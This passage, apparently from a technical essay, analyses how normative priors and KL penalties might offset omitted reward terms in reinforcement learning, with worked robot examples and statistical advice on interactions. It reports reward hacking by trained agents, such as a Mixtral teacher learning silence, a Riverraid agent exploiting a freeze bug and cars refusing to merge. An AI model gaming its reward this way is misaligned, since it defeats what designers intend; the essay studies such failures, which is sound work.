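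These proofs show that such value functions exist, but Cross and colleagues say the spike isn't particularly natural, and they don't estimate how often training would produce anything like it. Removing a penalty gradually is a much more regular change than adding a spike, so this result is a poor guide to the average outcome of an omission experiment. It does show that a small average error in the reward can't by itself guarantee good behaviour.

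Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, found severe loss from a more natural error. Their environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then a goal state, where the reward is a large amount M. Each attempt to leave the common state has only a small probability of success, and the agent returns there after reaching the goal. The intermediate state is a means to the goal, and the agent can stay in it indefinitely.

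Let M be 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state 1 in 100. An agent that keeps cycling earns about 9.8 points per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives 50 points for being in the intermediate state, as encouragement. Under this training reward, cycling earns about 10.3 points per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 50. The agent therefore stays, which earns −1 per step under the intended reward, the lowest of any policy. In the earlier geometric picture, the critical angle is tiny, so a slight turn of the reward's direction makes a very different corner optimal.

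Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment this sensitive. The agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and it can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. They cite an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. The error they study adds a mistaken incentive rather than removing a correct one, so their result applies most directly to experiments that substitute a poorer measure. But it may also matter for the prior. They show that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can confuse means with ends, because people choose steps for what they expect to gain later. For example, people wait at a kerb to cross safely, and a prior learned from their choices could assign value to the waiting itself.

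Learned rewards can also fail because optimisation takes the agent into unfamiliar situations. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. However, a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to the distribution of situations shifting as the policy improves.

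### A prior held in place by a KL penalty

In the common arrangement where the prior is the agent's base policy, a KL penalty keeps the agent near it. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the base policy chooses option a, and π(a) for the probability that the trained agent does. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

where the sum runs over all the options. It is zero when the two policies agree, and grows as the agent favours options that the base policy seldom chooses. Training maximises the expected training reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β holds the agent closer to the base policy.

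Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite the whole objective as the expected value of a single modified reward,

R(a) + β ln π₀(a) − β ln π(a).

The last term rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The middle term depends only on the base policy, so the prior adds a fixed reward of β ln π₀(a) to each option. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this reward is in effect a penalty, and it is largest for the options the base policy is least likely to choose.

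The best policy follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each option, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

R(a) − β(ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging this gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, exp(R(a)/β) as the evidence and the trained policy as the posterior. The prior in this sense is a distribution over behaviour. It contains no beliefs about what the designer wants, and a smaller β makes the reward count for more against it.

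The formula describes the end point of perfect training, with each complete route or text treated as one choice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says such limiting results are only suggestive of what happens in practice, and that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the agent has moved a set distance from the base policy. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in published training runs.

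### Two paths

An invented example shows what the formula predicts for the omission experiment. The delivery robot chooses between a harmful path that pays 10 points and a safe path that pays 8. The intended penalty for the harm is 6 points, so the harmful path should be worth 4. At omission size α, the training reward for the harmful path is 10 − 6(1 − α), or 4 + 6α, which exceeds the safe path's reward once α passes 2/3. A robot that only maximises its training reward always takes the safe path below that threshold and the harmful path above it.

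With a KL penalty, the odds of choosing the harmful path satisfy

ln[π(harm)/π(safe)] = ln[π₀(harm)/π₀(safe)] + (6α − 4)/β.

Suppose the normative prior is a base policy that favours the safe path by 50 to 1. For comparison, a neutral base policy takes each path half the time and has the same KL penalty. The table gives the share of choices that are harmful.

| Omission size α | Neutral, β = 1 | Normative, β = 1 | Neutral, β = 0.25 | Normative, β = 0.25 |
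|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.04% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.7% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 3% | 88% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 8% | 99.6% | 84% |
| 1 | 88% | 13% | 99.97% | 98% |

Each harmful choice reduces the intended reward by 4 points. At β = 1, full omission lowers the intended reward by an average of 3.45 points for the robot with the neutral base policy and 0.51 points for the robot with the normative one. The normative base policy therefore prevents about 85% of the loss. At β = 0.25 it prevents less than 2%, although its preference for the safe path is exactly the same.

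The prior acts like a fixed extra reward for the safe path. A preference of 50 to 1 is worth β ln 50 points, or about 3.9 at β = 1 and 1 at β = 0.25. With the penalty entirely gone, the harmful path earns 2 points more than the safe one. The prior outweighs this advantage when β is above about 0.51. Below that value, the robot does harm more often than not. Multiplying all the rewards by four has the same effect as cutting β to a quarter, so a prior that works in a test with small rewards may fail with larger ones unless the designer raises β in proportion.

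At β = 0.25, the prior still prevents about 85% of the loss at α = 0.75 and about 15% at α = 0.9. It moves the point at which the robot takes each path equally often from α = 0.67 to α = 0.83, so it has the same effect as about 16% of the original penalty. At every omission size, the robot with the normative base policy should behave as the other robot does at an omission size 0.16 smaller. The experimenter can test this prediction by sliding one measured curve along the α axis and checking whether it matches the other.

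Under the formula, the effects of the omission and the prior add up on the log-odds scale, so the two robots' lines are parallel. When average intended reward is plotted instead, the same robots' curves have different slopes, because the share of harmful choices can't go below 0% or above 100%. A prior that adds the same bonus at every omission size can therefore produce a significant interaction between omission and prior in intended reward. Such an interaction is not evidence that the prior responded to the missing term.

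### Where the fixed bonus fails

A KL penalty preserves whatever the base policy does, good or bad. Suppose the base policy takes the safe path only once in 10,000 choices, perhaps because it learned from couriers who always pushed through. At β = 1, the trained robot then takes the harmful path more than 99% of the time, even with the full 6-point penalty in place. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces this to about 0.1%. But with a KL penalty that weak, the good prior failed to prevent harm at full omission, so the designer needs to know how good the base policy is to choose β well.

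If the base policy never takes the safe path, π₀(safe) is zero and the formula gives zero for the trained robot too, whatever the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an outcome impossible under the base policy stays impossible as long as the KL divergence is finite. The same property would make a base policy with zero probability of harm a perfect safeguard.

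But learned base policies rarely have such zeros. Cohen and colleagues study a base policy that predicts what a trusted person would do. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful predictor can't rule out actions that the person would never take, so it gives them some probability. The agent can exploit this uncertainty. In the two-path example, suppose an unfamiliar street weakens the base policy's preference for the safe path from 50:1 to 5:1. At β = 1 and full omission, harmful choices rise from 13% to about 60%, even though the trusted person would be just as careful on that street.

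Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to simple ones. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, among other things, but not on how safely the trusted person behaved. More data helps very little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

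They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral before this training was the base policy, and the agent had a fixed total budget of KL divergence from it for each conversation. With a budget of 20 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the automatic scorer rated as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, the base model is likely to produce more of them.

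With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with only moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and chose the untrained teacher's over the agent's about 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger one. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget made empty replies more frequent with the larger budget and left them about as frequent with the smaller one. The experiment used an imperfect reward and no normative prior, and Cohen and colleagues say that their models were too weak to confirm the theorem. The results suggest that an omission experiment should report the total divergence over a whole task as well as the average per step, since a single early departure can change everything that follows.

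A proposed alternative base policy gives each action the lowest probability assigned under any plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior, and asks for help when those explanations disagree. In theory, staying close to this policy guarantees staying at least as close to the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it for a large model.

A KL penalty can also fail because of the reward itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the training reward as the intended reward plus an error. The error may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, a policy can have an arbitrarily high training reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy, yet do no better than the base policy on the intended reward.

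Suppose the base policy has a one in a billion chance of an outcome that mistakenly earns 1,000 points. An agent that raises the chance to 1% gains 10 points on average, at a divergence from the base policy of about 0.15. Now suppose another outcome earns a million points and has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. The agent can gain the same 10 points by raising that probability to 1 in 100,000, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. These probabilities fall with the cube of the reward, which makes the tail heavy. If they fell exponentially, as e⁻ˣ for a reward of x, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and the agent would gain nothing by seeking more extreme errors.

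Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty makes the intended reward grow without limit if the error is independent of the intended reward and the intended reward has no upper bound. An omission breaks the independence condition because the error is the missing part of the harm penalty, which is largest where the robot does the most harm. A light tail therefore does not ensure that the prior will compensate. In the two-path example, no reward exceeds 10 points, yet the prior still fails at β = 0.25. A heavy tail matters when the remaining reward includes rare, enormous values, as with trading profits but not parcel deliveries.

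Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found that the reward distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high reward. Using the highest-reward input 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why current training on imperfect rewards works as well as it does. Some researchers limit changes in the states an agent visits rather than in its actions, but Kwa and colleagues say KL divergence has the same weakness there.

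### A prior over what the designer wants

The predictions change if the prior consists of beliefs about the designer. Suppose the robot reads the reward function and treats it as evidence about the intended reward, as the agent built by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does. Before reading it, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the designer wanting a 6-point penalty for harm and 0.1 to the designer not minding harm. The robot then finds that the reward function doesn't mention harm.

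If the robot learns nothing from the omission, it still expects a penalty of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points for harm. The harmful path is then worth 4.6 points to it and the safe path 8, so it stays on the safe path. Stronger optimisation doesn't change this choice, because multiplying all the rewards and penalties by four also multiplies the expected penalty by four. The fixed bonus from a KL penalty doesn't grow with the rewards, so stronger optimisation can outweigh it.

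But the omission may well be informative. Suppose designers who care about harm forget to mention it only 5% of the time, while those who don't care never mention it. The probability that this designer cares is then

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31.

The expected harm falls to about 1.9 points, which leaves the harmful path worth about 8.1. The robot takes that path, although it began 90% sure that the designer would object. The break-even point is a forgetting rate of about 5.6%. If half of all caring designers forgot the penalty, the expected harm would be 4.9 points and the robot would avoid the harmful path. Whether this kind of prior makes up for an omission therefore depends on how careful the robot thinks designers are. The robot must also start with some probability that the designer minds the harm, because if that probability is zero, the reward function can't raise it.

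A robot of this kind may interpret a reduced penalty differently from a missing one. A missing penalty could be an oversight, but a written penalty of 1.5 points suggests the designer thought about harm and decided it mattered little. The robot might therefore take any written penalty at face value and learn nothing from a missing one.

| Omission size α | Written penalty | Cost the robot expects | Value of harmful path | Choice |
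|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Safe |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | Harmful |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | Harmful |
| 1 | None | 5.4 | 4.6 | Safe |

The robot does harm when most of the penalty has been removed, but not when all of it has. No fixed bonus can produce this pattern, because under the KL penalty harm becomes more likely with every increase in α. The reversal depends on two assumptions, however. A robot that knew why designers sometimes keep penalties small, for example to stop a poor driver from learning to stay parked, would give less weight to the written number. A robot that learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives, without seeing the formula, can hardly tell a penalty of 0.06 points from none.

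An experimenter can look for the reversal by adding an omission size of 0.99 and showing the agent the written reward function. An agent with a fixed bonus should behave almost identically at 0.99 and at 1, while an agent that treats a missing penalty as an oversight should be much safer at 1 than at 0.99.

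## What it shows if behaviour follows the size of the omission, or ignores it

Two things can follow the omission as the experimenter removes more of a reward term. One is the behaviour of the agents with the prior, which J_prior(α) measures. The other is the size of the prior's contribution, which is the gap between the two groups:

G(α) = J_prior(α) − J_none(α).

The prior may be contributing more at each step of the removal even if behaviour stays level, though a level line can look as if the prior does nothing. A thermostat similarly keeps a house at 20 degrees on colder days by making the boiler burn more gas. If agents without the prior get worse with each step and agents with it don't, the prior's contribution must be growing.

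Perceptual control theory, a branch of psychology, treats behaviour as a way of keeping certain quantities steady. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes the theory's Test for the Controlled Variable, in which the researcher guesses what a person is keeping steady, disturbs it, and watches whether the person cancels the effect. *Living Control Systems*, which applies the theory to honeybees, adds that a disturbance is the only way to identify such a variable. Removing a reward term is a disturbance of this kind. But a quantity can also stay steady because the disturbance never reached it. A deep cellar stays at the same temperature all year without a boiler, and removing a reward term won't change an agent's choices if the term never affected them.

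### Four patterns

The table gives invented scores on the intended reward, in points per delivery, at omission sizes of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Pattern | Without the prior | With the prior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups worsen in step | 6.5, 6, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 7.5, 7, 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Only the group without the prior worsens | 8, 7.5, 6.5, 5, 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 4 |
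| Neither group worsens | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The prior holds, then fails | 8, 7.5, 6, 5, 4 | 8, 8, 7.5, 7.5, 4.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5 |

When the curves for both groups fall in parallel, the prior in the table is still worth having because it adds a point at every omission size, but it prevents none of the loss. That result counts against this prior, not priors in general, because this one may fail to recognise the harm in question. The classifier that Al Nahian and colleagues used, trained on a children's comic strip about good and bad manners, rated shooting the bank robbers slightly more favourably, on average, than prompting them to surrender, so it can't replace a missing penalty for shooting people.

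The best result a supporter of the prior could hope for is that only the group without the prior worsens as more reward terms are removed. Value correction predicts this pattern, but so do several other explanations.

If behaviour stays the same as more of a reward term is removed, and agents with and without the prior behave alike, the experiment gives no evidence about whether the prior makes up for the missing reward. An experimenter who trained only agents with the prior might see their unchanged behaviour and report that the prior had worked.

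In the last pattern, the curve for agents with the prior stays nearly level up to α = 0.75, then drops almost to the curve for agents without it. A prior of fixed strength should produce this pattern when the reward for harm outweighs it. The drop may be sudden, like the jumps between corners that Karwowski and colleagues described.

A loophole can produce the same drop, because the norm avoidance that Alcaraz warns of becomes more rewarding as the omission grows. The experimenter can separate the two causes by checking how the prior scores the failed agents' behaviour. If the score is low, the task reward outweighed the prior. If the score is high but the intended reward is still low, the agents found a loophole, and a stronger prior of the same kind won't help.

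### From level behaviour to a supplied value

Suppose the agents with the prior stay close to the intended behaviour at every omission size. The argument from this result to value correction has six premises.

1. Agents with the prior score close to the maximum intended reward at every omission size.
2. The missing term was needed. Without it, the rest of the reward favours some other behaviour.
3. The agents were capable of finding that other behaviour.
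4. Some of the omission sizes were large enough to make it pay.
5. The score is independent of the prior.
6. The agents kept to the intended behaviour because of the norms in the prior, and not because the prior made them slow to change.

Therefore the prior supplied the missing value. Only the first premise comes directly from the curve for the agents with the prior, and it depends on the fifth premise.

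A small example shows how the second premise can fail. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, presents a teaching tool in which an agent learns to cross a grid of five squares by five. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, each other step costs 0.1, and falling into one of two pits costs 10 and ends the attempt. The goal is eight moves away and the nearest pit is four. Each reward counts for 95% as much as it would have one step earlier, so the route to the goal is worth

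10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38.

If falling into a pit earns R points, the route to the nearest pit is worth about 0.857R − 0.285. This exceeds 6.38 only when R is above 7.774, the threshold that Jueng reports. If an experimenter removes the pit penalty by degrees, R rises from −10 to 0. It stays well below the threshold, so the best policy goes to the goal at every omission size. Any prior that didn't interfere with learning would therefore appear to compensate fully for the missing penalty, even though a perfect learner would go to the goal without it.

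This sort of redundancy also occurs in larger problems. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a method that estimates another agent's reward from its behaviour. In one test, the researchers fixed the weights on the three features that appeared least in the data at 1, when the true weights were 8, 3 and 8. These large errors in the weights did almost no harm to the resulting behaviour. The researchers explain that the method already discards directions in which the data carry little information, so part of the tolerance comes from the method rather than the environment.

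The remaining reward terms can also compensate for the missing one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a faulty reward as a weighted mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. The resulting distortion in the trained policy depends on both the weights and how the spurious feature varies with true acceptability. If polite routes happen to be well paved and therefore fast, a robot rewarded for speed will look polite.

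Jueng's experiments show that the second premise needs more support than evidence that agents without the prior get worse. With the pit's reward set to +5, the best policy still goes to the goal, because the pit route is worth only about 4. Yet the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. It found the pit first, and since the pit ended each attempt, it rarely discovered the goal. With the reward at +20, the pit is the best destination, and the agent again ended there in all ten runs. The same behaviour therefore came from poor learning at +5 and from successfully learning a bad reward at +20. Jueng at first misread the +5 case as an agent exploiting a faulty reward, but distinguished the two by calculating the best policy for each reward. In an omission experiment, agents without the prior could likewise get worse because the weaker penalty no longer steers their exploration. A prior that prevented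 this would be helping agents learn the task, which is useful but is not value correction.

Weak agents threaten the third premise in the opposite way, because an agent that never finds the harmful shortcut can't take it. Karwowski and colleagues explain that training at first raises both the training reward and the intended reward, as long as the angle between them is below 90 degrees. The intended reward falls only later, if at all, when the policy reaches a limit of what is possible in the environment and training continues in a changed direction. They found such a fall in 19.3% of their experiments, and their analysis implies that it becomes more likely with more optimisation. Stopping early is therefore as misleading here as in the recommender example.

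The prior itself may weaken an agent, because one that has to satisfy both a classifier and a task reward may take longer to learn any shortcut, good or bad. One check is to add a harmless shortcut of the same length and difficulty, say through an empty yard. If the robot with the prior learns to use the yard but still avoids the shortcut through the crowd, weakness is a poor explanation for its good conduct.

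The fourth premise concerns the range of omission sizes. In the earlier example of two paths, the harmful path earns more reward only when α is above 2/3, so behaviour would be perfect in tests at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with or without a prior. More seeds would only make that misleading result look more certain. In Karwowski and colleagues' mixtures, too, the intended reward was less likely to fall when the angle between the rewards was small.

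The fifth premise fails if the experimenter uses the same classifier as the prior and as the judge, because training then selects agents that score well with the classifier, including agents that exploit its mistakes. Al Nahian and colleagues avoided this by scoring behaviour with separate labels that the agents never saw. Their classifier's average ratings suggest how much this mattered. Annoying teammates was rated more normative (0.345) than non-normative (0.218), while going south was rated less normative (0.279) than non-normative (0.365). If the classifier had also been the judge, annoying a teammate would have counted as better conduct than walking to the next room. However, the general rule behind the separate labels, taken literally, would also count annoying teammates as normative, because it includes any available action that is neither part of the shortest solution nor a cause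 of failure.

Using two different classifiers only partly helps, because models trained on the same stories are likely to make the same mistakes. For the delivery robot, the experimenter can avoid the problem by counting collisions. When the missing value is politeness or honesty, people who don't know which agents had the prior should judge at least a sample of the behaviour.

The shuffled prior described earlier tests the sixth premise.

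### Why growing help does not prove a response

The prior helps more as the omission grows, but this alone doesn't show that it responds to what is missing. A prior with the same influence at every omission size could still have a larger effect when more is missing.

An agent choosing between two options is easiest to sway when it is nearly indifferent. If p is the probability of a harmful choice, its log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], which are 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. A given shift in log-odds changes the probability most when it is near 50%. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from medicine. A treatment that lowers the log-odds of a bad outcome by 1 reduces a risk of 50% by 23 percentage points, to 27%, but reduces a risk of 27% by only 15 points, to 12%.

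A prior held in place by a KL penalty gives a constant push of this kind, as the formula for the trained policy showed. Suppose that gradually removing the reward's penalty for harm raises the log-odds of harm from −4 to 4, and that the prior always lowers them by 2.

| Omission size α | Log-odds without the prior | Log-odds with the prior | Harm without | Harm with | Harm prevented (percentage points) |
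|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | −2 | −4 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

The prior did the same thing in every row, although the help it gave varied with the size of the omission. That help grew from 1.6 points to 38 by α = 0.5, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the prior detects the missing penalty. Because the help shrank across the last three sizes, someone who tested only those might conclude that the prior was weakening.

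A prior that made up for the omission would lower the log-odds of harm by an amount that grew with α, from 0 at α = 0 to 2 at α = 0.25 and 8 at α = 1. Harm would therefore stay at 2% throughout, and the line for the agents with the prior would be flat instead of parallel to the line for those without it.

Medical statisticians know this problem. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* notes that the absolute benefit of an effective treatment should rise from low-risk to high-risk patients even if its relative effect is the same for all. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, propose a model in which patients at moderate risk gain most, which is the hump in the last column of the table. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls an interaction "mechanical"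 when it comes only from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, and "conceptual" when one factor changes the influence of the other. In his example, a buyer who already loves a house will probably buy it whatever its investment value, so the investment value has little effect on the probability of buying, although the buyer cares about it as much as anyone else.

The interaction analysis described earlier used the intended reward, so it can't separate the two kinds. The experimenter should repeat it with the log-odds of harm as the outcome:

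ln[p/(1 − p)] = c₀ + c₁α + c₂P + c₃αP,

with α and P as before. A constant push gives c₃ = 0. A prior that fills the gap completely gives c₃ = −c₁ and c₂ = 0. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows how completely a change of scale can remove an interaction. It simulates 1,000 observations in which two factors add up on a logarithmic scale. The interaction is significant in the raw data, but after taking logarithms its estimate is −0.018 with a standard error of 0.031.

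Simonsohn advises including the mechanical part for practical questions and leaving it out for questions about the underlying process. So a city needs the percentages to know how many collisions the prior will prevent, while a researcher needs the log-odds to know whether the prior responds to the omission.

Sometimes no scale is clearly right. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. If the extra risks added up, the combined figure would be 30.9. If the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The data are consistent with adding but not with multiplying, so the same numbers show no interaction on an additive scale and a strong negative one on a multiplicative scale.

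For agents, too, one kind of constant prior should produce parallel lines on the log-odds scale, but other kinds may not. One of the agents that Al Nahian and colleagues built multiplies the network's score for each action by a number from the classifier. The difference between two actions' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Suppose the safe action always scores 2, the harmful action's score rises from 1 to 5 as the penalty disappears, and the classifier multiplies the harmful score by 0.5 and the safe score by 1. Without the classifier, the log-odds of harm rise from −1 to 3. With it, they rise from −1.5 to 0.5. The classifier therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.5 under the full penalty and by 2.5 once the penalty is gone, although it applies the same two numbers throughout and has no information about the penalty.

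Averaging over agents causes the opposite error. Suppose two robots trained from different seeds have log-odds of harm of −4 and 4. On average they do harm half the time. A prior that lowers each robot's log-odds by 2 reduces their average harm only to about 44%, which looks like a drop of 0.23 in log-odds. The experimenter should therefore estimate the log-odds for each agent separately, or fit a model that lets agents differ. If each agent always makes the same choice at a given omission size, its log-odds are infinite, and the experimenter should instead compare the omission sizes at which agents in each group switch.

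### Two tests of a constant push

A constant push may come from the right norms and prevent a great deal of harm. But it is equally strong whether the designer forgot the penalty or wrote it in full, so it can be too weak when the omission is large and cause too much caution when nothing is omitted. The over-weighted arm, where the penalty is heavier than the designer intends, shows this excess caution.

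Suppose the delivery robot can pass close to a queue of people or go round the block. Passing the queue earns 10 points, but the designer subtracts 1.6 for the mild discomfort it causes, leaving 8.4. Going round is worth 8. The designer therefore wants the robot to favour passing the queue slightly, and with β = 1 and a neutral base policy it does so 60% of the time. At α = −0.5 the penalty for discomfort rises to 2.4 points, and the share falls to 40%. A constant push of 2 towards politeness lowers it further, to 8%. A prior that responded to the gap between the two penalties would instead push towards passing the queue and bring the share back to 60%.

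The test is whether the prior's influence on the *same choice* changes direction between a missing penalty and an excessive one. A constant push never changes direction, and neither does the multiplying classifier in the example above, since it lowers the log-odds of harm in every case. Berrington de González and Cox point out that a change of scale cannot remove an interaction in which the average effect reverses, so a reversal is much stronger evidence than a growing gap. In their example, women of normal weight who had used a type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of non-users, while among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk of non-users. They add that such reversals are relatively rare, and that researchers should usually test formally whether chance could have produced one.

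An unconventional intention, like the one behind the guide-dog robot, provides another test of a constant push. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 6 points for blocking the dog's path but loses 2 points for the time it takes. With β = 1, the log-odds of blocking are 6(1 − α) − 2. A push of 2 towards ordinary manners then has the following effect.

| Omission size α | Blocking without the prior | Blocking with the prior |
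|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 12% | 2% |

The damage grows and then shrinks, as the help did when the missing term was a penalty for harm. A prior that responded to the gap would keep blocking near 98%, but it would need some information about what this particular designer wants, because social norms alone favour getting out of the way. A prior made of general norms should therefore fail this test even if it replaces missing safety penalties very well.

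### What an average over omission sizes hides

One average benefit of the prior, taken over agents trained on a variety of incomplete rewards, can hide how the benefit depends on the size of the omission, though reporting only that average would make many experiments cheaper. In the table of four patterns, the prior that worsens in step and the prior that holds and then fails both have an average gap of 1 point. The first prevents none of the loss at any omission size, while the second prevents five sixths of it at α = 0.75 and one eighth at α = 1. A designer who expects to leave a penalty somewhat too light would want the second prior, but one who may forget the penalty entirely would do slightly better to look for something else.

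The average also depends on which omission sizes the experimenter chose. For the prior that holds and then fails, the average gap is 0.67 points over the first three sizes and 1.5 over the last three. Two laboratories could therefore test the same prior on the same robot and get averages that differ by more than a factor of two, without either making a mistake.

If the prior's contribution changes direction, the average may not describe any agent. Berrington de González and Cox say that averaging over groups that respond differently can be "essentially meaningless". In one study they cite, men who drank at least six cups of coffee a week had about a third of the risk of Parkinson's disease of men who drank none, while women showed no such difference. Similarly, if a prior has a large effect in one direction when a penalty is over-weighted and in the other when it is missing, the average could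 be near zero.

*Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends reporting how both relative and absolute benefits vary with a patient's risk before treatment. The equivalent here is to report the log-odds and the intended reward at each omission size, for both groups. An experimenter who recorded the omission size for every agent can do this later, even if the first analysis used only an average. Without that record, nobody can recover the breakpoint, test whether the two log-odds lines are parallel, or work out whether the result applies to another robot whose reward has a larger gap.

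A company that monitors robots already in use may have no record of how much each robot's reward omits. If the prior works perfectly, robots with badly incomplete rewards cause no more harm than the others, and harm is unrelated to how often the prior intervenes. An analyst could conclude that the prior makes no difference and recommend switching it off, just as someone who saw only a steady indoor temperature might conclude that the heating is unnecessary.

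## Experiments that distort the reward without a normative prior

Several teams have already measured parts of the curve for agents without a normative prior by training them on a distorted reward and scoring them on the intended one. Their results show how large the loss of intended reward can be and how suddenly it can appear.

### Nine distorted rewards

The usual starting point is the 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built nine distorted rewards in four simulated environments. In the first, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with many human-like drivers. In the second, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps social-distancing rules each day of an epidemic, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

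Each distorted reward has a wrong weight, concept or scope. A reward with a wrong weight includes every term but gives one too little weight. One with a wrong concept measures something other than what the designer cares about, such as average speed instead of travel time. One with a wrong scope covers only some of the places or times that matter.

| Environment | Distortion | Error | Intended reward fell | Fell abruptly |
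|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too light | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too light | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost too light | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
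| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five distortions lowered the intended reward, four of them abruptly as the researchers enlarged the agent's neural network. Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four wrong concepts. Weakening a reward term may be safer than replacing it, or the three harmless weights may have been too close to the right ones to change behaviour. The paper's appendix plots the results without listing the weights, so a reader can't tell whether "too light" means 90% of the proper weight or 1%.

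Leaving out the political cost is the only one of the nine that deletes a reward term and changes nothing else, so it corresponds to α = 1. The Riverraid shooting penalty is a good example of coincidental alignment. Its training reward favoured staying alive and not shooting, while the intended reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and the plane scores points for each checkpoint it passes, so their scores held up. (Some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, which also earned a high training reward.)

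### Sudden shifts in larger networks

The best-known case involves a self-driving car joining a motorway from a slip road. The intended reward favours short journeys, but the agents were trained on one that favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slightly slowing the cars behind them, while those with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping can increase a reward based on average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, or at 28 if they have to make room for a car merging at 25. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27.9 if the car merges and 28.6 if it stays put. If the measure is instead the average time to cover a kilometre, and the stopped car gives up after ten minutes, the result is 36 seconds if it merges and 60 if it doesn't. The two measures give the same ranking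 for almost everything ordinary drivers do, but opposite rankings when a car never moves.

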